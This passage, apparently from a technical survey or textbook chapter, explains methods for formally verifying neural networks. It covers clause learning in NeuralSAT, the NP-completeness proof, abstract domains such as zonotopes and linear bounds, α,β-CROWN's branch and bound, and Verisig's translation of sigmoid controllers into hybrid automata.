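Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, argue that Reluplex lost one of the main strengths of SAT solvers when it moved the ReLUs into the theory solver. That strength is conflict-driven clause learning, which records the reason for a contradiction as a new clause, a statement of the form "A or B or C". Reluplex could trace a contradiction to an earlier split and undo several splits at once, but it did not record the reason, so it could run into the same contradiction elsewhere.

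Their verifier, NeuralSAT, restores this technique. The following example is adapted from theirs. Suppose the solver already knows four things about neurons A to E:

- If A is active, B is active.
- If A is active and E is inactive, C is active.
- If B is active, D is active.
- C and D cannot both be active.

The solver made E inactive in its third decision and A active in its sixth. B, C and D must then be active, which contradicts the last statement. The solver traces the contradiction backward, eliminates B, C and D from the explanation, and derives a new clause, "A is inactive or E is active". It then returns to its third decision and discards the three after it. Since E is still inactive, the clause forces A to be inactive. The clause also holds in every other part of the search.

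NeuralSAT also changes the theory solver, which uses linear programming to check whether the current choices are consistent and then bound propagation to compute limits on the outputs. If the limits rule out a violation, the current choices are contradictory, and the solver adds a new clause. Otherwise, the limits on hidden neurons may show that some undecided neurons are stable, so the solver can fix them without splitting.

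Learned clauses also make it worthwhile to restart a search that has begun with poor choices. NeuralSAT restarts after, for example, 300 cases or 50 seconds, and tries the neurons in a different order while keeping the clauses. A verifier that records no clauses would lose almost all its progress when it restarted. On one difficult benchmark, clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems NeuralSAT solved by 53 percent. This is good evidence that the combination helps on hard queries, though easy queries may end before the solver learns much.

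Marabou's developers were still adding clause learning in 2024. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier extension that records why each case is impossible, so that a separate program can check the result. Isac and colleagues suggest that the same records could be used to learn clauses.

### Why every method can be slow

Any Boolean formula can also be translated into a ReLU network, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be a fast SAT solver. This is the main idea behind the proof that verification is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a short piece of evidence lets us check a "yes" answer quickly, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it.

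The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses that each contain three variables or their negations. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this formula as an example:

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)

Let the network's inputs be 0 for false and 1 for true. Small pieces of network then reproduce the logic:

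- "Not x" is 1 − x.
- "a or b or c" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 otherwise.
- "And" adds the results for all the clauses and requires the sum to equal the number of clauses.

With X1 true and the other variables false, the first two clauses give 1 and the third gives 0. The sum is 2 instead of 3, so this assignment fails. Making X2 true as well raises the sum to 3, which satisfies the formula.

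However, a network's inputs can be any real numbers, and the proof has to exclude values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added an expression for each input, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), and required it to lie between 0 and a small number ε. They intended this to accept only inputs near 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepts everything from 0 to 1. If every input is 0.5, every "not" also gives 0.5, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause counts as satisfied. The network would therefore accept even contradictory formulas.

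Sälzer and Lange's correction is ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which equals 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. They also repaired the argument that verification belongs to NP, so the theorem holds even though its original proof was flawed. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample as the evidence, without showing that it could be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of active and inactive neurons. Fixing that list makes the network linear, so linear programming can quickly check whether a suitable input exists.

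The problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for a network with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard if every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed negative value or one fixed positive value. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the query's size. This is consistent with the measurements on real networks, where the number of unstable neurons matters more than the total number of neurons.

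The difficulty of verification also depends on the number of inputs. The 3-SAT translation uses one network input for each Boolean variable, so larger formulas need networks with more inputs. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) prove in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, verification time is polynomial in the number of neurons. Each neuron divides the input space along a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent, and having few inputs limits how many regions these divisions can create. With 300 neurons in one layer and two inputs, there are at most 45,151 regions. With five inputs the limit is about 20 billion, and with 300 or more inputs it reaches 2^300. Deep networks can have far more regions than shallow ones with the same number of neurons, so this result does not mean that ACAS Xu is easy to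 verify.

The SAT ReLU benchmark in the verification competition turns the proof into test cases. Ladner and colleagues report that its designer generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables, and encoded each one as a network with a single hidden layer, which has one neuron for each clause and two for each variable. The first output must be at least 1, which means the formula is satisfied, and the second must be at most 0, which excludes inputs other than 0 and 1. Because the correct answers are known in advance, the benchmark can reveal verifiers that give wrong ones.

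### Smooth activations and δ-decisions

Marabou handles sigmoid and tanh (a similar S-shaped curve) by incremental linearization, because splitting on neurons does not make a sigmoid network linear. It starts with linear bounds around the curve and looks for a violation. If the values it finds do not lie on the curve, it adds new lines that exclude them and searches again. Pulina and Tacchella's method used a similar loop.

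Replacing both ReLUs in the running example with the sigmoid σ gives y = σ(x1 + x2) + σ(x1 − x2), which has a maximum of about 1.462 at (1, 0). Suppose the query is whether y can reach 1.47, and a loose approximation allows both neurons to output 0.75 at that point, although each neuron's true output is 0.731. The tangent to the sigmoid at z = 1 lies above the curve for every z between −2 and 2, so the solver can safely add it as an upper limit for both neurons. The two tangents give y ≤ 1.462, which proves that y cannot reach 1.47. Other queries may need many rounds of adding such limits, and if the value in the query equals the true maximum, the process may never finish.

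Some solvers avoid this difficulty by deciding a query only up to a small tolerance δ. The best known is dReal, which Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong and Edmund Clarke introduced in 2013. It starts with a box containing all allowed values of the variables and uses interval arithmetic to discard parts of the box where some constraint cannot hold. It then halves what remains and repeats. It stops when nothing is left, or when it reaches a box so small that the constraints hold there to within δ.

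The two possible answers mean different things:

- "Unsat" means that the original formula has no solution. This answer is exact, and for a verification query it means that the property holds.
- "δ-sat" means that the formula has a solution if every constraint is loosened by δ. The original formula may or may not have one.

For the sigmoid network, the correct answers are:

| Query | δ | Correct answer |
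|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 1.45 | 0.001 | "δ-sat", because the network reaches 1.45 |
| y ≥ 1.47 | 0.001 | "unsat", because the network cannot reach even 1.469 |
| y ≥ 1.47 | 0.01 | either one, because the network reaches 1.46 but not 1.47 |

A verifier built on such a solver can report "holds" when the solver returns "unsat". When the solver returns "δ-sat" and a point, the verifier should run the network on that point and report "violated" if the violation is real and "unknown" otherwise. A smaller δ can settle more of these cases but usually takes longer, and no positive δ guarantees an answer for a property that holds with no margin.

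How the formula is written also affects the tolerance. If z1, z2, h1, h2 and y each have their own equation, the solver may loosen every equation by δ. In the sigmoid example, the combined effect on y can exceed 3δ, and in a deep network large weights can amplify it further. The number of variables is another limit, since halving the range of each of 20 inputs once produces about a million boxes.

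## What do abstract domains keep of a network, and what do they discard?

Abstract interpretation works on whole sets of inputs at once, whereas a solution to a mixed-integer program or a logical formula is a single input and the values it produces. It encloses the set of values a layer can produce in a simpler set, such as a box, and passes the simpler set through the next layer. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the method in 1977 to analyze computer programs.

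An abstract domain is the family of simple sets that an analysis uses. An abstract transformer is the rule that carries one of these sets through a layer. It is sound if, for every set S in the domain, its result contains everything the layer can produce from S. If every layer's transformer is sound, the last set contains every output the network can produce from the first set.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) divides the work into three tasks: represent the allowed inputs as a set in the domain, push that set through the network, and check the condition on the result. Because the final set is an over-approximation, the answer can only be "holds" or "unknown". *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) justifies this approach on the grounds that satisfiability and mixed-integer methods require a lot of computation. It adds that the accuracy of the result depends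 heavily on the domain.

### Intervals

The simplest domain stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. If a layer's inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, its weighted sums have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying a ReLU to a neuron's two limits gives the limits of its output.

In the running example, both inputs have midpoint 0 and half-width 1, so z1 and z2 have half-width 2 and range from −2 to 2. This means h1 and h2 range from 0 to 2, and y ranges from 0 to 4. All of these ranges are exact except that of y, which is computed as if the two neurons were independent.

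### Zonotopes

A zonotope writes each value as a midpoint plus multiples of noise variables ε1, ε2, …, which range independently from −1 to 1. Different neurons can share noise variables. *From Points to Sets* (2026) describes the two properties that make this form convenient: it represents weighted sums of the values exactly, and the limits of any value are its midpoint plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

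The inputs of the running example are x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so z1 = ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2. If the network added z1 and z2 directly, ε2 would cancel and leave 2·ε1, which ranges from −2 to 2. Intervals would give −4 to 4 for the same sum.

An unstable ReLU bends, and a zonotope cannot. The standard rule therefore encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l), follows the line halfway between them, and adds a new noise variable to cover the error:

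h = λz + μ + μ·ε_new, where μ = −λl/2

With l = −2 and u = 2, this is h = 0.5z + 0.5 ± 0.5. The network becomes:

- h1 = 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2 + 0.5·ε3
- h2 = 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 − 0.5·ε2 + 0.5·ε4
- y = 1 + ε1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4

The range of y is therefore −1 to 3. The upper limit is tighter than the 4 from intervals, but the lower limit is looser, even though a sum of two ReLUs can never be negative. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the constrained zonotope, which fixes this by adding the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z for each unstable neuron. That raises the lower limit to 0 but leaves the upper limit at 3, and computing the limits requires a linear programming solver. According to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected, the work behind NeuralSAT includes CLAD, a constrained abstract domain that Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed in 2026.

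Curved activation functions don't need a special method. For tanh, *From Points to Sets* uses the slope of the straight line between the curve's endpoints, plus an error term. For inputs between −2 and 2, this gives tanh(z) = 0.482z ± 0.283.

In 2018, Gehr and colleagues introduced AI2, which brought zonotopes to neural networks. According to *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026), AI2 defined general transformers for fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, relies on several zonotope domains. It also uses them for queries about more than one network, where shared noise variables can relate the networks to each other.

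### Linear bounds: DeepPoly and CROWN

DeepPoly, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, keeps each neuron between two linear functions. CROWN, published in 2018, is mathematically identical, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. For an unstable ReLU, the two functions are:

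αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line usually has slope α = 0 or α = 1, so it is one of the triangle's two lower edges.

To bound an output, the method works backward from it:

1. Start with y = h1 + h2.
2. Replace each h with one of its lines. Both coefficients are positive here, so an upper limit on y needs the upper lines: y ≤ (1 + z1/2) + (1 + z2/2). A negative coefficient would require the lower line.
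3. Replace z1 and z2 with their formulas. The x2 terms cancel, leaving y ≤ 2 + x1.
4. Take the largest value over the square, which is 3.

For a deeper network, the method repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer. The lines depend on l and u, so the method must first bound the hidden neurons the same way, starting with the first layer.

The lower limit depends on the slope α. Slope 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. Slope 1 gives y ≥ 2·x1 and a limit of −2. Slope 0.5 gives y ≥ x1 and a limit of −1, the same as the zonotope. These limits match because the zonotope rule is the special case in which both lines have the same slope, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

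A good choice of slope can make the approximation much tighter. For a neuron whose input ranges from −1 to 9, the region between the lines has an area of 45 with slope 0 and 5 with slope 1. The zonotope's parallelogram has an area of 9, and the triangle 4.5. Singh and colleagues report that DeepPoly was more precise than earlier methods while handling large networks. By also dividing the inputs into smaller groups, they produced the first proofs that a network withstands rotations of an image.

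### Star sets

A star set consists of a center point, a list of directions, and linear inequalities on the coefficients that multiply those directions. A zonotope is a star set whose only inequalities are −1 ≤ ε ≤ 1 for each coefficient ε. Star sets allow other linear inequalities too, so the part of a star set on either side of a linear boundary is also a star set. This lets star sets represent each case of a ReLU exactly.

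The exact rule splits a star at z = 0, with h = z where z ≥ 0 and h = 0 where z ≤ 0. In the running example, neuron 1 cuts the input square along one diagonal, and neuron 2 cuts both halves along the other. The four resulting stars are the four triangles in the original table, so y ranges from 0 to 2.

The approximate rule adds h as a new variable, constrained by the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation, to avoid the division. It gives a range of 0 to 3, and finding each limit requires solving a linear program.

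| Domain | Range of y | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | The range of each neuron | Every relation between neurons |
| Zonotopes | −1 to 3 | Linear dependence on shared inputs and on earlier errors | The limits h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | 0 to 3 | One upper and one lower line per neuron, traced back to the inputs | The limit h ≥ z |
| Approximate stars | 0 to 3 | All three triangle inequalities, for all neurons together | Which case of each ReLU applies |
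| Exact stars | 0 to 2 | Everything | Nothing, but each unstable neuron can double the number of stars |

Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, implemented all of these domains except intervals in one tool and compared them on ACAS Xu. The fourth property holds for 42 of the 45 networks and fails for three:

| Method | Networks proved | Violations found | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 1 | 0 | 5 s |
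| DeepPoly-style bounds | 0 | 0 | 7 s |
| Approximate stars | 32 | 0 | 19 s |
| Exact stars | 42 | 3 | 470 s |
| Reluplex | 42 | 3 | 11,880 s |
| ReluVal | 42 | 3 | 27 s |

The DeepPoly-style bounds did better on the third property, although the paper gives the number proved as both 10 and 19. The zonotope and DeepPoly methods tested here are Tran and colleagues' own versions, so the original tools might perform differently. ReluVal, in the last row, uses interval bounds with some linear information and repeatedly divides the input region. It settled every network about 17 times faster than exact stars, so a weak domain combined with splitting can be faster than an exact one.

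The nnenum verifier also uses star sets, but moves between several levels of approximation so that it divides stars only where it has to.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Zonotopes, linear bounds and approximate stars all give an upper bound of 3 in the running example. Salman and colleagues explained that these methods relax each ReLU separately, using only the range of its input, so none of them can give a better bound than the linear program that uses the triangle relaxation for every neuron. They also proved that several methods based on the dual problem, an alternative way of bounding the same optimum, have the same limit, which they named the convex relaxation barrier.

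To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, they solved that linear program in full, including a separate program for the upper and lower limits of every hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The following results are for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They show the share of test images that the network gets wrong either as they stand or after an allowed change:

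| Training | Allowed change per pixel | Failures found | Limit from mixed-integer solver | Limit from best triangle relaxation | Limit from fast bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To be easy to certify | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the first two networks, reaching the barrier improved on the fast bounds by about 10 percentage points but left a gap of about 45 points between the improved bounds and the failures found. The mixed-integer solver had an hour per image and still ran out of time on many, so the true figures for these two networks lie between the second and third numbers in each row. The barrier hardly matters for the third network. It limits what these methods can prove about a given network, but training can produce networks on which they work well.

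### Functions that defeat a domain

A different network can compute the same function and may have better bounds, so building networks suited to the analysis might avoid the barrier. Baader and colleagues call an analysis precise if it gives the exact output range on every box of inputs, and they ask which functions have at least one ReLU network for which the analysis is precise.

The absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows how linear bounds can be more precise than intervals. For x between −1 and 1, interval analysis bounds each ReLU term between 0 and 1, so it bounds their sum between 0 and 2. Linear analysis bounds the two terms above by (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, the true maximum. Interval analysis is not precise for any ReLU network that computes |x|, whereas linear bounds can be precise for every convex piecewise linear function of one input.

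With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation can fail to give exact bounds. For example, max(x, y) can be written as y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs are between 0 and 1, the relaxation's upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. The upper bound on max(x, y) is then (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), while the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that every finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has this problem on some box.

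Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, obtained similar results for classification. They gave a data set of three points on a line for which every ReLU network has some true robustness condition that intervals cannot prove. For networks with one hidden layer, they placed points two units apart with alternating labels and required robustness within a radius α of each point. Such a network can always satisfy this requirement, but intervals can never prove it when there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine points for α = 0.5.

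These theorems concern exact results. But an earlier theorem shows that for any continuous function and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that even its interval bounds are correct to within that tolerance. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network. Mirman and colleagues reported that in 2021 the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 color photographs was about 60 percent, compared with more than 95 percent for ordinary accuracy.

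Baader and colleagues report that training with intervals has consistently produced better certified networks than training with tighter relaxations, which are harder to optimize. A loose domain such as intervals can therefore be a good choice for training even if it is a poor one for checking a network that somebody else has trained.

### Relaxing several neurons together

One way around the barrier is to relax a group of neurons jointly. In the running example, z1 and z2 each range from −2 to 2, but the pairs that real inputs produce fill only the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. The sum h1 + h2 never exceeds 2 over this diamond, so a two-neuron relaxation can include that bound and immediately prove the limit of 2.5.

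The improvement depends on knowing that the two neurons' inputs lie within the diamond. Over the full square from −2 to 2, both neurons could output 2 together, and a joint relaxation would be no tighter than two separate triangles. Salman and colleagues list the use of such boxes, which ignore correlations within a layer, as one of the main sources of looseness.

Baader and colleagues proved that every piecewise linear function of one input can be represented by a network with a single hidden layer that multi-neuron relaxations analyze precisely. But a group of k neurons has up to 2^k combinations of cases, so verifiers can relax only small groups jointly.

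*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still considers one neuron at a time, but gets past the barrier by using all the inputs to the neuron's weighted sum instead of the sum alone. The cutting planes h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2, which together solved the running example's linear program without branching, are inequalities of this kind. A fast propagation method using such inequalities produced better results than the strongest possible method within the barrier.

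### Splitting the problem

Branch and bound avoids the barrier by changing the problem each relaxation solves. With linear bounds, splitting on the neurons of the running example gives the same five limits as the earlier linear programs (3, 2, 3, 2 and 2), without a linear programming solver.

Verifiers can also split the input region into smaller ones. As the regions shrink, more neurons become stable and the lines fit the remaining neurons more closely. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but poorly for images, which have thousands. For images, verifiers usually split on neurons instead. Once every unstable ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear, so the search must end, though possibly after an enormous number of cases.

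α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with this search, and its name refers to two sets of numbers that it adjusts to improve them. The first set contains the slopes α of the lower lines. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so the verifier can tune all the slopes by gradient methods, much as training tunes weights. Suppose a network computes h1 − 0.3·z1, whose true minimum is 0. Slope 0 gives a lower limit of −0.6, and slope 1 gives −1.4. Slope 0.3 gives exactly 0.

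The β values address a weakness of splitting on neurons. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, ordinary bound propagation cannot use the condition that defines a branch. In the branch of the running example where neuron 1 is active, that neuron is linear, with h1 = z1, and the lower line for h2 is 0. This gives y ≥ x1 + x2, which can be as low as −2 on the square. The lower limit on y was 0 before the split, so splitting has made it worse.

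The missing information is that z1 ≥ 0 throughout the branch. β-CROWN includes it through a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that sets the weight of the condition. Since β·z1 is never negative in this branch, subtracting it can only lower the bound:

y ≥ z1 ≥ z1 − β·z1 = (1 − β)(x1 + x2)

The last expression is a lower bound wherever z1 ≥ 0, and the verifier can minimize it over the whole square without checking that condition. With β = 1, the result is y ≥ 0, which is exact. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting β at any time. In a large network, it tunes the slopes and one β per split together.

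All of this uses the same matrix operations as running a network, which graphics processors do quickly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of regions simultaneously. The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much the search adds. SuperSimple, which uses CROWN and tuned slopes but never splits, proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Some of the difference is because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and counted as participating in fewer benchmarks.

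### Clipping the input region

A bound that fails to prove a condition over a whole region may still prove it over part of that region. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) use this in *Clip-and-Verify*, an addition to α,β-CROWN. In the running example, the first bound, y ≤ 2 + x1, proves the limit of 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so a violation could only occur where x1 is between 0.5 and 1.

On this smaller region, z1 and z2 range from −0.5 to 2, and the upper line for each ReLU becomes h ≤ 0.8(z + 0.5). Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so clipping the region proves the limit without a split.

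Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because it replaces the remaining region with the smallest box that contains it. Their other method, complete clipping, keeps the exact inequality and uses it to tighten the limits of individual hidden neurons. β-CROWN could in principle tune those limits during the search too, but hidden neurons far outnumber outputs, so existing tools computed the limits only once, at the start. Complete clipping needs only one multiplier when there is one inequality, and can find its best value by sorting a short list of candidates, but with several inequalities it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

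The savings vary between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | With complete clipping | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| Components of computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

On the last benchmark, relaxed clipping was faster, at 1,194 seconds, because complete clipping's extra work per subproblem outweighed the time saved by having fewer subproblems. Complete clipping helped most on the hardest problems. With it, α,β-CROWN finished a stability proof for one quadrotor controller in about 29 hours, but with relaxed clipping or no clipping, it reached the three-day limit.

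### Why these methods displaced general-purpose solvers

Of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, all but the sampling tool SobolBox compute bounds or sets layer by layer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had also won every competition from 2021 to 2025, as Zhou and colleagues note. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and a mixed-integer solver with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

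The main reason is speed per subproblem. Zhou and colleagues replaced their clipping procedure with Gurobi, limited to ten simplex steps to get a quick approximate answer. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, compared with 0.0028 seconds for their procedure, with similar accuracy. A linear programming solver may produce a tighter bound when it runs to completion, but in the same time a graphics processor can split the problem many times and bound all the parts.

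The difference is largest on image classifiers. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, Marabou proved no queries in the benchmarks based on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes of photographs. β-CROWN proved 119 queries on CIFAR-100 and 135 on Tiny ImageNet, and adding clipping and cutting planes raised these totals to 131 and 144. Marabou's results came from an earlier competition on different hardware, but that is unlikely to explain why it proved none.

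Exact optimization still has an advantage where each additional split takes a lot of computation or achieves little. *Fit-LRP* (2026) uses linear programming to find the best possible final linear bound for nonlinear functions in physical control systems. When combined with existing methods for tightening hidden-layer bounds, it can outperform the best GPU-based branch and bound on the hardest instances while running on CPUs. It needs far fewer subproblems, but its linear programs do not yet run on GPUs.

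## How does a network that controls a machine become a hybrid automaton?

A network that steers a car or balances a robot runs repeatedly. It reads the machine's state, outputs a command, and reads the state again a fraction of a second later, after the command has taken effect. Control engineers call the machine the plant and describe it with differential equations, which give how fast each quantity changes. A hybrid automaton can represent both the plant and the network, so tools built for control systems can analyze the closed loop they form.

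### Why one query is not enough

A query about a network alone covers a single pass from input to output. A verifier might prove that a car's controller always brakes when the car ahead is close. But whether the cars collide also depends on their speeds, the brakes and every later command. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues note in *Verisig 2.0* (2021) that it is unclear which condition on the network alone would make the closed loop safe.

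The team that used Marabou to look for loops in a robot's navigation joined several copies of the network. This works if linear formulas describe how the machine moves from one state to the next. Most machines do not behave that way, because their equations contain sines or products of variables, and their state changes continuously between commands. Engineers could train a ReLU network to imitate the machine and verify the two networks together, but *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) points out that it is not clear how a proof about the imitation would apply to the real machine.

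Closed-loop tools compute a reachable set, which contains every state the machine can reach within a time limit from any allowed starting state. If the set contains no unsafe states, the machine is safe for that period.

### Hybrid automata

A hybrid automaton has five parts. In a heater with a thermostat, they would be:

- **Modes:** the heater is "on" or "off".
- **Differential equations, one set per mode:** the temperature rises by 2 degrees per hour in "on" and falls by 1 degree per hour in "off".
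- **Invariants, which must hold while the automaton stays in a mode:** the heater stays in "on" only while the temperature is at most 21 degrees.
- **Guards, which allow a jump to another mode:** the heater can switch off when the temperature reaches 21 degrees.
- **Resets, which change variables during a jump:** a clock that measures the time since the last switch goes back to 0.

A ReLU network fits this definition directly, with one mode for each combination of active and inactive neurons. The running example would have four modes, one for each triangle of the input square. But each unstable neuron can double the number of modes, and *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) reports that such automata are usually too large to be practical. Verisig avoids this problem for sigmoid and tanh networks by using one mode per layer.

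### How Verisig turns a sigmoid into motion

The translation relies on a property of the sigmoid's derivative:

σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))

Fix a neuron's weighted sum z and define g(t) = σ(tz). At t = 0, g is σ(0) = 0.5, whatever z is. At t = 1, g is σ(z), the neuron's output. By the chain rule, g changes between those times at the rate

g′ = z·g(1 − g).

A tool that can solve differential equations can compute the sigmoid of z by starting g at 0.5 and solving g′ = zg(1 − g) over one unit of time. For tanh, g starts at 0 and the equation is g′ = z(1 − g²).

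The automaton has two variables for each neuron in a layer, one for z and one for g. It works through the network as follows:

1. In the starting mode, the g variables hold the network's inputs. The automaton leaves this mode immediately.
2. The jump into a hidden layer's mode sets each z to the weighted sum of the current g values plus the bias. It then sets every g to 0.5 and the clock t to 0.
3. In that mode, each g follows its differential equation while z stays constant. At t = 1 the g values are the layer's outputs, and the automaton jumps to the next layer.
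4. The last jump computes the network's output u from the final g values.

The layers reuse the same variables, so a network with N neurons in each hidden layer needs 2N variables, plus t and u.

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the translation with a network that has two inputs and one hidden layer:

u = 3σ(0.3·x1 + 0.2·x2 + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.2)

The input x1 lies between 2 and 3, and x2 between 1 and 2. All the weights are positive and the sigmoid always increases, so u is smallest at (2, 1) and largest at (3, 2). The automaton has three modes. In the middle one, the two neurons develop like this:

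| t | g1 from (2, 1) | g2 from (2, 1) | g1 from (3, 2) | g2 from (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.668 | 0.679 |
| 1 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.802 | 0.818 |

The final jump computes 3·g1 + 5·g2, which is about 5.69 from (2, 1) and 6.49 from (3, 2). These are the limits of the network's true output range.

To close the loop, Verisig combines this automaton with one for the plant. The plant runs until its next command is due, and a jump then passes its measurements to the network. The plant's clock pauses while the network's modes run, because time in those modes is used only to compute sigmoids. When the last mode has produced the new command u, the plant resumes with it.

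### An exact automaton and an approximate solver

Ivanov and colleagues proved that the translation is exact, meaning that the values u can reach in the automaton's last mode are the same as the outputs the network can produce. But the reachable set of a nonlinear automaton generally can't be computed exactly, so the solver has to approximate it.

They used Flow*, a tool for hybrid automata that predates Verisig by several years. Flow* computes a flowpipe, a chain of sets that each contain every state the system can be in during a short time interval. Each set is a Taylor model, which consists of a polynomial p and an error interval I. The true value always lies within p + I. Taylor models can be added and multiplied:

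- (p1, I1) + (p2, I2) = (p1 + p2, I1 + I2)
- (p1, I1) × (p2, I2) = (p1·p2, B1·I2 + B2·I1 + I1·I2), where B1 and B2 are intervals containing all values of p1 and p2

The flowpipe is an over-approximation, so only an actual run of the system can confirm a violation.

The translation also makes the solver do unnecessary work. Only the value of g at t = 1 matters, but Flow* has to follow g all the way from t = 0.

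### What can be decided in principle

A problem is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the correct answer. Huang and colleagues note that reachability is undecidable for closed loops in general, because it is undecidable even for nonlinear systems without a network. Ivanov and colleagues obtained three positive results for a sigmoid network on its own.

With one hidden layer, the exponentials can be removed by changing variables. In the example above, let a = e^(−x1/10) and b = e^(−x2/10). The two neurons become:

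- 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)·a³·b²)
- 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)·a·b⁵)

Multiplying by the denominators leaves polynomials in a and b, and a classical procedure can decide whether statements about polynomials with rational coefficients are true. The theorem therefore requires the weights to be rational and each input to have a fixed range. It also requires constants such as e^(−0.1), which come from the biases and the input limits, to be rational. The example doesn't meet this last requirement, because e^(−0.1) is irrational. Ivanov and colleagues consider the condition mild, since an arbitrarily small change to the numbers can satisfy it.

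With more hidden layers, this substitution fails because the outputs of one layer appear inside the exponentials of the next. The problem is still decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a number theory statement about exponentials, is true. This result also requires rational weights and biases, and input and output conditions written with polynomials.

The third result needs no conjecture and applies to networks of any depth. Reachability for these networks is δ-decidable, so a solver can decide it up to a small tolerance, as dReal does for formulas. A related tool, dReach, provides this guarantee for hybrid automata, while Flow* does not. In Ivanov and colleagues' tests, however, dReach could not handle more than a few dozen variables and Flow* handled several hundred, so they used Flow* for their experiments.

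### Mountain Car and a quadrotor

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error. A car too weak to climb a hill directly must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. It receives 100 points for reaching the top and loses 0.1·u² points at each step, where u is the acceleration command, between −1 and 1. A controller is usually considered to have solved the task if it averages at least 90 points over 100 runs from random starting positions, even if it does badly from some of those positions.

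Ivanov and colleagues checked a stronger condition, that the car scores at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. Their network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Its behavior varied greatly with the starting position, which made the approximation loose, so they divided the range into 13 intervals. Verisig proved the property for 12 of them in about three hours in total. It failed on the interval from −0.6 to −0.59, and a run from −0.6 then scored 88. The car loses at most 0.1 points per step, so that run must have taken about 120 steps or more. For most of the other intervals, Verisig proved that 100 steps were enough.

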